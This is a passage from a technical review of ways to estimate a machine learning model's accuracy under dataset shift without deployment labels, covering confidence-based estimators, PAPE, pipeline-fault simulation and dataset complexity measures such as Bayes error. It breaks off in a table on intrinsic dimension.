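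The distance between fine-tuned embeddings, which come from the model after training on the task, gave the worst predictions of accuracy on two of the three tests, but it was by far the best measure for ranking single examples. Given one new example that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the regression on this distance gave the first a higher probability of being correct about 82% of the time for product categories and 68% for language inference. The regression on the three drift scores did so 60% and 53% of the time, and chance is 50%.

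A measure can correctly rank examples by how likely the model is to get them wrong and still predict accuracy badly, because the ranking doesn't show how many it will get wrong. If every example in a new dataset is further from the training data than the model's own test examples were, a regression fitted to those test examples will predict low accuracy for the whole dataset, even if the model does nearly as well as before. When a model trained on telephone conversations moved to fiction, its accuracy fell from 87.9% to 84.1%. The prediction from fine-tuned embeddings was off by 7.2 points, while the prediction from the three drift scores was off by 0.9. Evaluators can therefore use fine-tuned embeddings to help choose which examples a person should check, but shouldn't use them to estimate accuracy.

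*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains* (2025) raises a related doubt about whole datasets. Similarity and drift estimates may correlate with accuracy across many domains without reliably showing which of two domains or models will do better. For example, a correlation over fifty regions may not help a company much if it has to choose between two regions for a release.

### Distances against confidence and learned error predictors

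Distances have predicted losses in accuracy less well for images. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested many established distances, including Fréchet distance and MMD, and concluded that they did not reliably estimate performance under shift. The drop in a classifier's average confidence predicted performance better, reducing the prediction error by 46% on several realistic and difficult shifts.

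This seems to conflict with Elsahar and Gallé, whose best measure on reviews was a distance. A likely reason is that their review collections mostly differed in the same way, by product, while Guillory and colleagues combined natural changes with artificial ones. A blur and a rotation could move a set of images equally far in Fréchet distance but have very different effects on accuracy. In the COIL-100 photographs, a clear shift to new camera angles did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

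Distances may still add useful information to a classifier's confidence. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) argues that confidence reflects how much the classes overlap but does not capture well whether the model has seen that type of input before, which distance from the training data can partly indicate.

For tabular data, the main comparison is *Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift* (2022), which used ten datasets. The researchers altered labelled data artificially, so they didn't need many naturally different collections. Because they knew the correct labels, they could measure the loss in accuracy after each alteration. They then trained several kinds of performance predictor on some kinds of alteration and tested them on other kinds.

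Predictors built on shift metrics did not generalise well to the new alterations. Error predictors, which learn to recognise the inputs on which the model makes mistakes, did consistently better. Dataiku, the software company behind the study, lists each predictor's average error on each dataset in its code repository, *Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift*. On average across the ten datasets, the two predictors based on shift metrics were wrong by about 7.1 and 6.4 percentage points, and the error predictor by 1.1.

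The gap varied by dataset. On the bank dataset, shift metrics were wrong by only 0.1 points, leaving almost no room for improvement. On a dataset of astronomical observations, the metrics were wrong by 11 and 14 points and the error predictor by 2.3. All the alterations were artificial and changed the inputs of records whose labels were already known. This favours an error predictor, because it learns from the reference labels and would miss a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

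Error predictors are also weak on single inputs. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), they explained less than 30% of the variation in the model's error across inputs. They still helped pick out groups of inputs with high error. In deployment, they found between 40% and 90% of the high-error inputs. False alarms almost always made up less than a quarter of the inputs they flagged, though this share sometimes reached 40%.

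In *Estimating Model Performance Without Labels*, NannyML, a company that develops software for monitoring models, also argues that measures of drift can't accurately quantify its effect on performance, even when a complex model combines them. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it develops an alternative, but the independent results for images and tables are consistent with it.

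### Shifts unlike those used to fit the line

A regression of accuracy on distance assumes that the next shift will resemble the earlier ones. Suppose a retailer fits a line to shifts between product categories, and then a fault cuts every review off after ten words. The line was not fitted to shortened reviews, so the accuracy it predicts could be too high or too low. The same is true if customers begin to use a familiar word in a new sense.

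The standard experiment hides this problem because the dataset left out usually comes from the same collection as the rest. The 506 pairs of reviews are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from 23 collections and mostly represent one kind of shift, from one product to another. A stricter test leaves out all the datasets that represent one kind of shift.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) covers more kinds of shift than earlier work, comparing ten methods for predicting performance on 29 shifted datasets. It also provides 1,444 trained models so that researchers can test new methods on the same basis. It finds that diverse and complex natural shifts remain difficult for these methods. Good results on artificial noise and blur are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on data from a new hospital or country.

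The regression can also fail for a new model. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026) studied 13 detectors of faults in radio signals under simulated shifts of increasing severity. It measured each detector's loss as the fall in its AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random faulty signal above a random normal one. The average loss rose from 0.002 under the mildest shift to 0.064 under the most severe. But detectors that relied on few of the five available signal properties lost much more than those that combined all five.

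The study therefore tried to predict the loss from statistics measured before any shift. When it left out one detector at a time, its regression explained 47% of the variation in losses, with a typical error of 0.028, compared with about 0.038 for always guessing the average. The result was almost the same when it instead left out one of the four kinds of fault. A property of the model can thus provide information that a distance between datasets cannot, although these shifts were simulated.

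### Splitting a loss into two parts

Once some deployment labels arrive, an evaluator can work out how much of a loss comes from different inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and labels. Let e_ref(x) and e_dep(x) be the model's chance of error on input x in the reference data and in deployment. The rise in error is then

Σ (P_dep(x) − P_ref(x)) e_ref(x) + Σ P_dep(x) (e_dep(x) − e_ref(x)).

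The first sum is the effect the new mix of inputs would have had if the model's error on each input had stayed the same. The second is the effect of the change in those errors. Suppose a model serves two groups.

| | Reference share | Deployment share | Reference error | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 50% | 5% | 8% |
| Group B | 20% | 50% | 25% | 30% |

The overall error rises from 9% to 19%. If only the shares had changed, it would have risen to 15%, so the change in inputs accounts for 6 points of the increase and the change in the relation between inputs and labels accounts for the other 4.

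The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the evaluator changes the errors first and the shares second, the changed relation accounts for 3.4 points and the inputs for 6.6. Both splits are correct, because some of the loss occurs only when the two changes happen together. An evaluator who compares splits between models or months should use the same order each time.

An input distance depends only on the difference between P_dep and P_ref. In this example, PSI is 0.42 whether the changed relation adds 0, 4 or 20 points to the error. A regression on distance therefore works best when the second sum is small and the more distant inputs are also harder. Both conditions are plausible for product reviews, where words such as "excellent" and "broken" mean much the same in every category, but much less so for loan defaults before and during a recession.

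The two parts can also cancel each other out. If group A's share had risen to 95% instead of falling to 50%, the new mix would have lowered the error by 3 points and the changed relation would have raised it by 3.1. The overall error would have been 9.1%, almost the same as before, even though the model had become worse for both groups.

If accuracy falls because the inputs have changed, the developer can collect more training examples like the new ones, and old labels for such examples are still valid. If it falls because the relation between inputs and labels has changed, the old labels are no longer reliable and the developer needs new ones.

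The second sum includes the effect of anything the dataset doesn't record, such as a rise in the average age within group B, so it doesn't always measure a true change in the relation. Adding age to the data would move this part of the loss from the second sum to the first. e_ref(x) is unknown for inputs that never occurred in the reference data, so the evaluator has to report their share of the loss separately.

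An average can also hide uneven losses. A two-point rise in overall error may be a 20-point rise for a tenth of the patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) introduces SHIFT, a set of statistical tests for such uneven losses. SHIFT has an aggregate test and a more detailed test for both covariate shift and outcome shift, the paper's term for concept shift. The study validated SHIFT on simulated data with known causes and applied it to two real cases. It found no existing method that covered all four tests, so it adapted others, including MMD, for comparison.

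All such analyses need enough deployment labels to measure the second sum. With 200 labelled examples from the two-group population, the 95% interval around the 19% error extends about 5.4 points either way, which is more than the 4 points that the changed relation contributes. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way takes about 1,500 labels. Reaching the same precision for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population takes roughly as many labels from that subgroup alone.

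## Can accuracy be estimated without labels from deployment?

A deployed model's confidence in its answers is some evidence of its accuracy before any labels arrive. Several methods estimate deployment accuracy from these confidences and the labelled reference data. Each method needs an assumption about the shift, because no single method can work for every kind of shift, as Garg and colleagues proved.

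### Average confidence and difference of confidence

The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, which matches its accuracy if the model is calibrated in deployment.

In the clinic example, the model predicts "ill" for every patient with a positive test. On the reference data, its predictions are correct for 67% of patients with a positive test and 95% of those with a negative one. Suppose its confidence scores equal these figures. When the share of positive tests rises from 24% to 45%, its average confidence falls from 88% to 82.1%, which implies an error rate of 17.9%. This estimate is correct if the rise came from a change in referrals. The estimated error rate is about 3 points too high if the cause was an outbreak, and about 15 points too low if it was a faulty batch of tests.

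Neural networks are often overconfident even on reference data. **Difference of confidence**, which Guillory and colleagues found better than distances on images, accounts for this by subtracting the drop in average confidence from the measured reference accuracy. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence on reference data, and its average confidence in deployment is 89%. Using average confidence as the estimate gives a deployment accuracy of 89%, while difference of confidence gives 84%. The second estimate assumes that the model is still overconfident by five points. If the shift has raised its overconfidence to 12 points, the true accuracy is 77%.

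A developer can also correct the overconfidence first. Temperature scaling does this by dividing the network's raw scores by one number, chosen on the reference data, before converting them into probabilities. In Garg and colleagues' tests, it reduced the average error of the average-confidence estimate from 18 percentage points to 6 on natural shifts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But a correction fitted to reference data often fails on new data. On satellite images, temperature scaling reduced the error from 34 points to 13, which is still too large to be of much use.

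Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, derived valid confidence intervals for average confidence. If each of 2,000 answers has a calibrated confidence of 90%, the measured accuracy will fall within about 1.3 points of 90% in about 95% of such samples. The interval accounts only for chance, so it would be just as narrow if the model had become overconfident by 12 points.

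### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed **average thresholded confidence** (ATC), which doesn't require the model's confidences to be accurate probabilities. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of reference examples below it equals the model's error rate on the reference data. If the model is 90% accurate there, 10% of reference examples fall below the threshold. If 18% of deployment examples fall below the same threshold, the estimated deployment accuracy is 82%.

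The examples below the threshold don't all have to be mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reference examples fall below it, and the model is wrong about 60 of these and right about 40. Since the model makes 100 mistakes in all, the other 40 must be above the threshold, where they offset the 40 correct answers below it. ATC's estimate is accurate in deployment only if these two groups remain equal in size. Suppose that 180 of 1,000 deployment examples fall below the threshold, which gives an estimate of 82%, and the model is right about 70 of them. The estimate is correct only if the model also makes 70 mistakes above the threshold. If it makes 150 there, its accuracy is 74%.

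Garg and colleagues proved that the numbers of hesitant correct answers and confident mistakes stay equal in one simple setting. Their proof concerns two numerical features, but a classifier that recognises animals can illustrate it. The classifier relies partly on the animal's shape, which always indicates the right answer, and partly on the background, which usually does. If misleading backgrounds become more common and nothing else changes, both groups grow in the same proportion and ATC remains accurate. If clear shapes also disappear from the data, hesitant correct answers can become rarer while confident mistakes remain, in which case ATC overestimates accuracy.

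They tested ATC on images and text, mostly with one standard network for images and a small language model for text. They compared it with the two confidence methods above and with two-model disagreement, in which a developer trains a second copy of the model with different random choices and estimates the error as the share of inputs on which the copies disagree. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points, after temperature scaling. "New kinds" means that the classes stay the same but their members differ, as when a model that learned "dog" from terriers must recognise poodles.

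| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidence | Two-model disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruption | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
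| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row, but its advantage over earlier methods varied more than the two-to-fourfold improvement that Garg and colleagues report. On microscope images of cells, ATC was wrong by 4.5 points and the best alternative by 4.8, while on natural changes to ImageNet it was seven times better. Two-model disagreement did especially badly on text. One likely reason is that both copies start from the same pre-trained language model and make many of the same mistakes, which don't count as disagreements.

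All the methods gave inaccurate estimates to some degree when the data contained new kinds of familiar classes. On four such datasets, ATC's average error ranged from 7 to 18 points. Garg and colleagues also tried to improve difference of confidence by fitting a regression to labelled shifts, but those shifts involved only familiar kinds, and the relation between confidence and accuracy was different for new kinds. On new kinds of living things, the regression reduced the error of difference of confidence from about 24 points to 13, while ATC's error was only 10 without any regression.

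The choice of score can also affect ATC's estimate. Besides the highest probability, Garg and colleagues tried negative entropy, Σ p ln p, which also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but a higher negative entropy. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues observed in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (2023) that ATC uses only the order in which a score ranks the examples. With two classes, nearly all common scores give the same order and so the same estimate. With more classes, the estimates can differ, but the differences were small in tests on tweets and banking queries. Maaz and colleagues recommend the highest probability, although negative entropy usually did better in Garg and colleagues' tests.

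### Other signals in the predictions

A failing classifier often puts too many inputs into a few classes. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023) combines this sign with the model's confidence in a single score. The score is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of predicted probabilities, which has one row per input and one column per class, divided by the largest possible value. With four inputs and two classes, the score is 1 if the model is certain of every answer and assigns two inputs to each class, 0.71 if it is certain but assigns all four to one class, and 0.5 if it gives every input a 50% chance of each class.

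Across three models, this score explained an average of 99% of the variation in accuracy on artificially corrupted photographs of 200 bird species, compared with 73% for ATC's estimate. These percentages measure how well a line fits, not how far an estimate is from the true accuracy. An evaluator still needs labelled examples of shifted data to convert a score into an accuracy estimate. The score would also be misleading for a clinic during an outbreak, when a good model should put most patients into one class. Deng and colleagues found that it still worked when classes were moderately imbalanced, and they discuss possible remedies for severe imbalance.

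Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, measure how strongly one step of further training on the new data would change the network's last layer. They use the model's own predictions as labels where it is confident, and random labels where it isn't. A larger change suggests lower accuracy. Like the nuclear norm, this score correlates with accuracy but isn't an estimate of it. *ALSA* (2025) instead estimates accuracy from the raw scores a network computes before converting them into probabilities.

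### Lines through many models

A different approach compares many models on the same pair of datasets. When each model's deployment accuracy is plotted against its reference accuracy, the points often lie close to a line. John Miller and colleagues described this pattern in 2021 and called it **accuracy-on-the-line**. The points usually fit a straight line best when the axes are stretched near 0 and 100%. An evaluator who knows the line can estimate a new model's deployment accuracy from its reference accuracy, but fitting the line requires deployment labels.

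Christina Baek and colleagues found a way around this in 2022, which they called **agreement-on-the-line**. Without labels, an evaluator can still measure how often two models give the same answer on each dataset. Where models' accuracies on the two datasets lie on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks tend to lie on nearly the same line. In an invented example, one pair agrees on 90% of reference inputs and 80% of deployment inputs, and another pair on 84% and 70%. On the rescaled line through these two points, a model with 92% reference accuracy has an estimated deployment accuracy of about 84%. In practice, an evaluator would need many more pairs, and so a collection of models trained for the same task.

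The linear relationship doesn't hold on every dataset. Miller and colleagues reported weaker correlations on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, and under some artificial corruptions of small photographs.

Models with higher reference accuracy can even have lower accuracy in deployment, so a developer who chooses the model with the best test score may choose one of the worst for deployment. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data together with nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the task, can be enough to cause this. A model can fit a mislabelled training example by giving weight to nuisance features. This may add few errors on reference data, where those features vary as they did in training, but it can cause many once they take other values. The paper proved a lower limit on the deployment error of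 linear classifiers under such conditions. It adds that shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the grass around it, can have the same effect.

### A ceiling instead of an estimate

An estimate of accuracy can be close on average but badly wrong when a shift greatly reduces accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg compared several earlier methods across many image datasets and found that they usually overestimated accuracy, and by more when the true accuracy was lower.

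Their own method, disagreement discrepancy, instead uses a critic to set an upper bound on the error. If a model has a 9% error rate on reference data, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of reference inputs and 20% of deployment inputs, the bound is 25%, or about 30% after allowing for sampling error.

In their experiments, the ceiling on error remained informative even when accuracy had fallen by 70 percentage points. They also found that training the critic produces a score, without using labels, that correlates with how far the ceiling is above the true error. An evaluator can use this score to lower the ceiling, but the true error is then more likely to exceed it. Mishra and Liu made the ceiling tighter but somewhat less reliable, and found that the true error still stayed within it much more often than within the estimates from earlier methods.

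An estimate of 18% error and an upper bound of 30% can both be correct for the same model. For a film recommender, the estimate is probably more useful. A hospital that would withdraw a model if its error exceeded 25% learns from the upper bound that it can't yet rule out an error that high.

### PAPE and recalibration for the deployment data

A model that is calibrated on reference data can become miscalibrated when the mix of people changes, because calibration averages over different kinds of people. Suppose a model gives 100 reference applicants a score of 0.8. Half are young and half are old, and 90% of the young and 70% of the old are positive cases. The model is calibrated at this score, because 80 of the 100 are positive. If only 20% of the deployment applicants with this score are young, and the rate within each age group stays the same, 74% are positive.

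*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this with probabilistic adaptive performance estimation, or **PAPE**. The method first trains a domain classifier to give each reference example an importance weight. In the example, young applicants get a weight of 0.4 and old ones a weight of 1.6. PAPE then fits a new calibration curve to the weighted reference data, which maps the score of 0.8 to 45 × 0.4 + 35 × 1.6 = 74 positive cases per 100. Finally, it applies this curve to the deployment scores and adds up the expected numbers of right and wrong answers of each type. It does not change the deployed model's scores or answers.

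PAPE estimates each type of answer separately, so it can also estimate measures other than accuracy, such as F1. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases the model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Białek and colleagues proved that, apart from chance variation, the accuracy estimate is off by at most the calibration error that remains in deployment. An evaluator can't measure that error without labels.

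PAPE was tested on US census data. Five prediction tasks, such as whether a person has a high income, in each of 50 states gave 250 datasets. Five kinds of model were trained on data from 2015, with data from 2016 as the reference, and their performance was estimated on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. Removing cases with too little data or a model worse than chance left 959 pairs of dataset and model, with 36,557 batches.

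Białek and colleagues measure estimation errors in standard errors, which describe how much accuracy varies by chance between batches of 2,000 examples. For a model that is right 80% of the time, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. The last column of the table uses that figure to convert their results to percentage points.

| Method | Average error for accuracy, in standard errors | In points, for a model with 80% accuracy |
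|---|---|---|
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| Calibration without weights | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| Difference of confidence | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.41 |
| Assuming no change | 1.62 | 1.45 |

PAPE estimated accuracy best, but it beat importance weighting by less than a tenth of a point. The shifts were also mild, since assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an error of only about 1.5 points. Chance alone would leave an error of about 0.8 standard errors, so the better methods were all close to the lowest error possible. PAPE's advantage was larger for F1 and in the batches where performance had changed most.

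ATC, the best method in Garg and colleagues' tests, was barely better here than assuming that performance had not changed, and for F1 it was worse. ATC was designed to estimate accuracy, and its earlier successes were mostly on images with many classes and much larger shifts. An evaluator therefore can't assume that methods will rank the same on tabular data as on images.

Three of the four authors work for NannyML, a monitoring company whose *Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE)* documents the method for users of its software. The comparison would be more convincing if an independent group repeated it, particularly with larger shifts.

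Białek and colleagues state that PAPE will not work under concept shift and cannot recalibrate for inputs outside the support of the reference data. It also needs more labelled reference data as the number of features grows, because good weights become harder to estimate. They consider it best suited to data with few features.

### Changes in the population and faults in the pipeline

Importance weighting and PAPE both treat a change in the recorded inputs as a change in the people or things they describe. A software fault can also change the inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will cancel. If subscribers really listen less, more of them will cancel. But recorded activity also falls when the software fails to match some subscribers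 with their listening records and fills in zeros, which doesn't make anyone more likely to cancel.

They simulated both causes and compared two ways of estimating the model's F1 score. Importance weighting gives more weight to inactive reference subscribers. Optimal transport pairs each new record with a reference record and uses that record's label. This assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes have not. The table gives the average error in F1, multiplied by 100.

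| Cause | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Records go missing | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method works when the shift has the cause it assumes, but does worse than using no method when the shift has the other cause. When both causes were present, neither method did better than assuming no change.

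Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two changes separately on labelled reference data. Suppose that age is newly missing from 60% of deployment records.

1. The evaluator uses the pipeline's own logs to find the fault and its rate.
2. She deletes age from 60% of the reference records at random, and fills the gaps in the same way as the deployed software does.
3. She weights the reference records so that the features untouched by the fault, such as country and listening activity, match the deployment data.
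4. She runs the model on the altered records and scores its answers against the known labels, using the weights.

Their method also covers changes in how the software calculates a feature, and out-of-date values, which the evaluator reproduces by giving the model older versions of the reference records. They tested it by simulating faults in real datasets that already contained changes in the population. The next table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points. They used twelve datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular datasets.

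| Dataset and fault | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Both changes reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift, missing values | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| TableShift, changed calculations | 3.3 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Cancellations, missing values | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Cancellations, out-of-date values | 12.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Cancellations, changed calculations | 13.5 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
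| Loan defaults, missing values | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Loan defaults, changed calculations | 8.6 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Reproducing both changes gave the best accuracy estimate every time, though the gain for loans with missing values was tiny. For F1, however, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate for loan defaults with missing values. Leest and colleagues did not include PAPE or ATC in the comparison.

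The main experiments also assumed that the evaluator had correctly identified every fault and had the records needed to reproduce it. In a further test with four simultaneous faults, the estimates got worse as more faults went unidentified. Real pipelines may have faults that were never logged.

The same approach can estimate how much a repair would help, by running the test with and without the fault. In a twelve-week simulation, failing to match subscribers with their profiles affected many records in week 6, but repairing this would have helped little. Correcting how the software recorded payment methods would have helped most. In week 12, replacing out-of-date activity values with current ones would have lowered F1.

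In the same case, the method missed a sharp fall in the model's performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who cancelled nearly doubled from the week before. The simulated faults did not cause this fall, and neither the fault logs nor the reweighted inputs reproduced it. Labels arrived only after 37 days, and until then the service would have continued to rely on an estimate that was much too high.

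### Which method does best, and what defeats them all

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 disagree on which method is best. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) tested methods under covariate shift and label shift. Methods built to predict accuracy generally did best, and difference of confidence did very well. Methods adapted from calibration and from quantification (estimating how common each class is) sometimes did very well and sometimes failed badly. Kivimäki and colleagues, two of whom also work for NannyML, found that plain average confidence beat more complex methods in many of their tests on synthetic data with covariate shift, but that the ranking depended heavily on the case.

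The methods rank differently again on medical images. In tests on artificially altered heart scans, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports average estimation errors of about 15 points for uncorrected confidence, 10 after temperature scaling and 3 for ATC. Correcting confidence separately for each class reduced the error from about 10 points to 4 for temperature scaling, and from 14 to 5 for difference of confidence. A single correction for all classes can give poor estimates when rare classes need a different one.

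All of these methods fail under concept shift because they take their information about labels from the reference data. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped in deployment, every estimate would stay near the old accuracy. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows covariates and labels to shift together, but it assumes that only a few features shift with the labels, which it calls sparse joint shift.

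The other common cause of failure is inputs that fall outside the reference data, although an estimate can still be right if the model's confidence on those inputs happens to match its accuracy.

One way to judge an accuracy estimate is by how many labelled examples would do as well. ATC's average error of 11.4 points on new kinds of living things is about what an evaluator would get by labelling a dozen randomly chosen images, even for a model that is right only half the time. Matching its error of 0.8 points on natural changes to ImageNet would take about 2,000 labelled images for a model with 70% accuracy. An evaluator who suspects new kinds of input, or a changed relation between inputs and labels, can therefore learn more from an afternoon of labelling than from any of these methods.

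## What do measures of dataset complexity show?

A model's error depends on how good the model is and how hard the data are. If the error rises from 9% to 15% in deployment, a better model might bring it back down, or the new inputs might be so ambiguous that no model could do much better. Complexity measures describe how hard a dataset is to learn or classify. Researchers use "complexity" for at least three properties: how much the classes overlap, how many ways the inputs can vary, and how difficult the task is for a particular kind of model.

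A dataset can be simple by one of these properties and complex by another. In an invented example, a hospital wants to predict a side effect from which of two drugs, A and B, each patient takes. Its patients are split equally among those who take both drugs, only A, only B, and neither. The side effect occurs in 90% of patients who take exactly one drug and in 10% of the others. A rule that predicts the side effect only for patients who take exactly one drug is right 90% of the time, yet one popular complexity measure gives this dataset the worst possible score.

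### How much the classes overlap

That measure comes from a set that Tin Kam Ho and Mitra Basu proposed in 2002. They traced the difficulty of a classification task to three causes: classes that the recorded features cannot tell apart, too few examples for the number of features, and a complicated boundary between the classes. In *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018), Lorena, Garcia and colleagues surveyed the measures that followed and collected 22 of them in a free software package.

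**Fisher's discriminant ratio** looks at one feature at a time. It compares how far apart the class averages are with how much the feature varies inside each class:

r = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ Σ (x − μ_c)²

Here n_c is the number of examples in class c, μ_c is the feature's average in that class, and μ is its overall average. The survey defines F1 as 1/(1 + r) for the feature with the largest ratio r. This measure is unrelated to the F1 score of a classifier. For two equally common classes whose values form bell curves two standard deviations apart, r is 1 and F1 is 0.5. The best threshold misclassifies about 16% of examples in that case.

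In the hospital example, half of the patients with the side effect take drug A, and so do half of those without it. The same is true of drug B, so r is zero for both features and the measure is 1, its maximum. The measure is also misleading when the boundary between classes is diagonal. Suppose that borrowers default exactly when their debts exceed their savings, and that debts and savings are independent and spread evenly over the same range. The measure is then 0.67, which suggests a harder task than separating the two bell curves, but a straight line separates the borrowers without error.

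Two other measures use all the features together. The **share of points on a class border** uses a minimum spanning tree, which is the network that links all the examples with the shortest possible total length. It is the share of examples with a link to an example of another class. The **leave-one-out nearest-neighbour error** gives each example the label of the most similar other example and counts how often this label is wrong.

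Suppose six patients have test results of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the last three are ill. The network links each patient to the next. Only the link from 3 to 5 joins a healthy patient to an ill one, so the border share is two in six. The nearest-neighbour error is zero. If a clerk wrongly records the patient at 6 as healthy, the border share rises to four in six and the nearest-neighbour error to three in six. A high value can therefore result from wrong labels rather than a hard task. Researchers have used this sensitivity to find mislabelled examples.

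The border share also depends on sample size. It was a third for six correctly labelled patients, but with 600 patients and the same gap between the classes it would be a third of one percent. Lorena and colleagues warn that a finite sample shows only the apparent complexity of a task. For example, a dataset with one example per class is always easy to separate, however hard the real task is.

Lorena and colleagues describe a 2018 study that used all of their measures to predict the accuracy of four kinds of classifier, with good results. The most useful measure was the leave-one-out nearest-neighbour error, followed by the border share. The nearest-neighbour error is itself the error of a simple classifier on the same data, which makes the result less impressive. An evaluator with the labels can train the intended classifier and measure its error directly. Their survey also found that most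 studies had not checked how much each measure contributed to their results.

### The lowest error any model could reach

Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier could reach on a given distribution. In the hospital example it is 10%, because one patient in ten does not follow the group's pattern and nothing in the records shows which one.

An evaluator does not normally know these probabilities, but the nearest-neighbour error gives some information about them. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, for two classes and an unlimited sample, Bayes error lies between

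(1 − √(1 − 2e))/2 and e,

where e is the nearest-neighbour error. If e is 18%, Bayes error is between 10% and 18%.

The reason is that, in an unlimited sample, an example's nearest neighbour is practically identical to it, so the neighbour's label is like a second draw with the same probabilities. If the more common label has probability p, the two draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p). In the hospital example this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, and Bayes error is 10%, the bottom of the range. If instead 36% of patients have an even chance of the side effect and the outcome is certain for the rest, any prediction is wrong for half of the 36% on average, and the nearest-neighbour error and Bayes error are both 18%. The nearest-neighbour error alone therefore can't show whether Bayes error is 10% or 18%.

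The lower limit on Bayes error is unreliable with a real sample, because the nearest neighbour may be quite different from the example, especially when there are many features. This adds errors that more data would remove, so a measured error of 18% could come from a task with a Bayes error close to zero. The upper limit still holds, apart from chance variation, because no classifier can do better than Bayes error on average.

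Bayes error also depends on what the dataset records. If kidney function determined which patients had the side effect, adding it to the records could reduce Bayes error from 10% to zero. For a model with a 12% error, more training on the original records could lower the error by at most two percentage points, while adding a blood test for kidney function might lower it much further.

DataEval, an open-source toolkit for checking image datasets, includes a function that estimates Bayes error from nearest neighbours. The company ARiA developed the toolkit, which is part of JATIC, a suite of testing tools from the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. It is intended for people who test image classification and object detection models. The DataEval tutorial on feasibility advises them to change the problem if it is inherently too difficult for any model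 to reach the performance they need. For example, if a task requires an error below 5% and Bayes error is at least 10%, further training can't close the gap, but a better camera or broader categories might.

That advice is sensible if the estimate is right. But an introductory DataEval page says the Bayes error tool can "accurately calculate the maximum performance of your dataset", which is too strong. Even with unlimited data, the nearest-neighbour error gives only a range for the Bayes error, and the embedding used to find neighbours can change the result.

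According to its documentation, the DataEval toolkit also checks whether a dataset is large enough, measures dataset shift, and bounds a model's performance under covariate shift. One of its distances uses a minimum spanning tree, as the border share does. When points are labelled "reference" or "deployment" instead of by class, more links between the two groups mean that the datasets overlap more.

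### How many ways the inputs can vary

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe its inputs. Photographs of an object on a turntable may each have thousands of pixels, but if only the angle changes, one number specifies each picture, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

The usual estimate comes from the distances between neighbours. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of examples within it. On a flat surface the number grows fourfold, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d. If T_j is the distance from an example to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that example is

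(k − 1) / Σ ln(T_k/T_j),

where the sum runs over the nearest k − 1 neighbours. With k = 3, neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 give a dimension of about 1.3, while neighbours at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 give about 7.4. In many dimensions, most of the neighbours are at almost the same distance. The estimate for the whole dataset averages the inverse of this figure over all examples and then inverts the result.

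In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied this method to well-known image collections. The ranges in the table come from using 3 to 20 neighbours, and the accuracies are the best published at the time.

| Dataset | Pixel values per image | Intrinsic dimension | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 | 99.8% |
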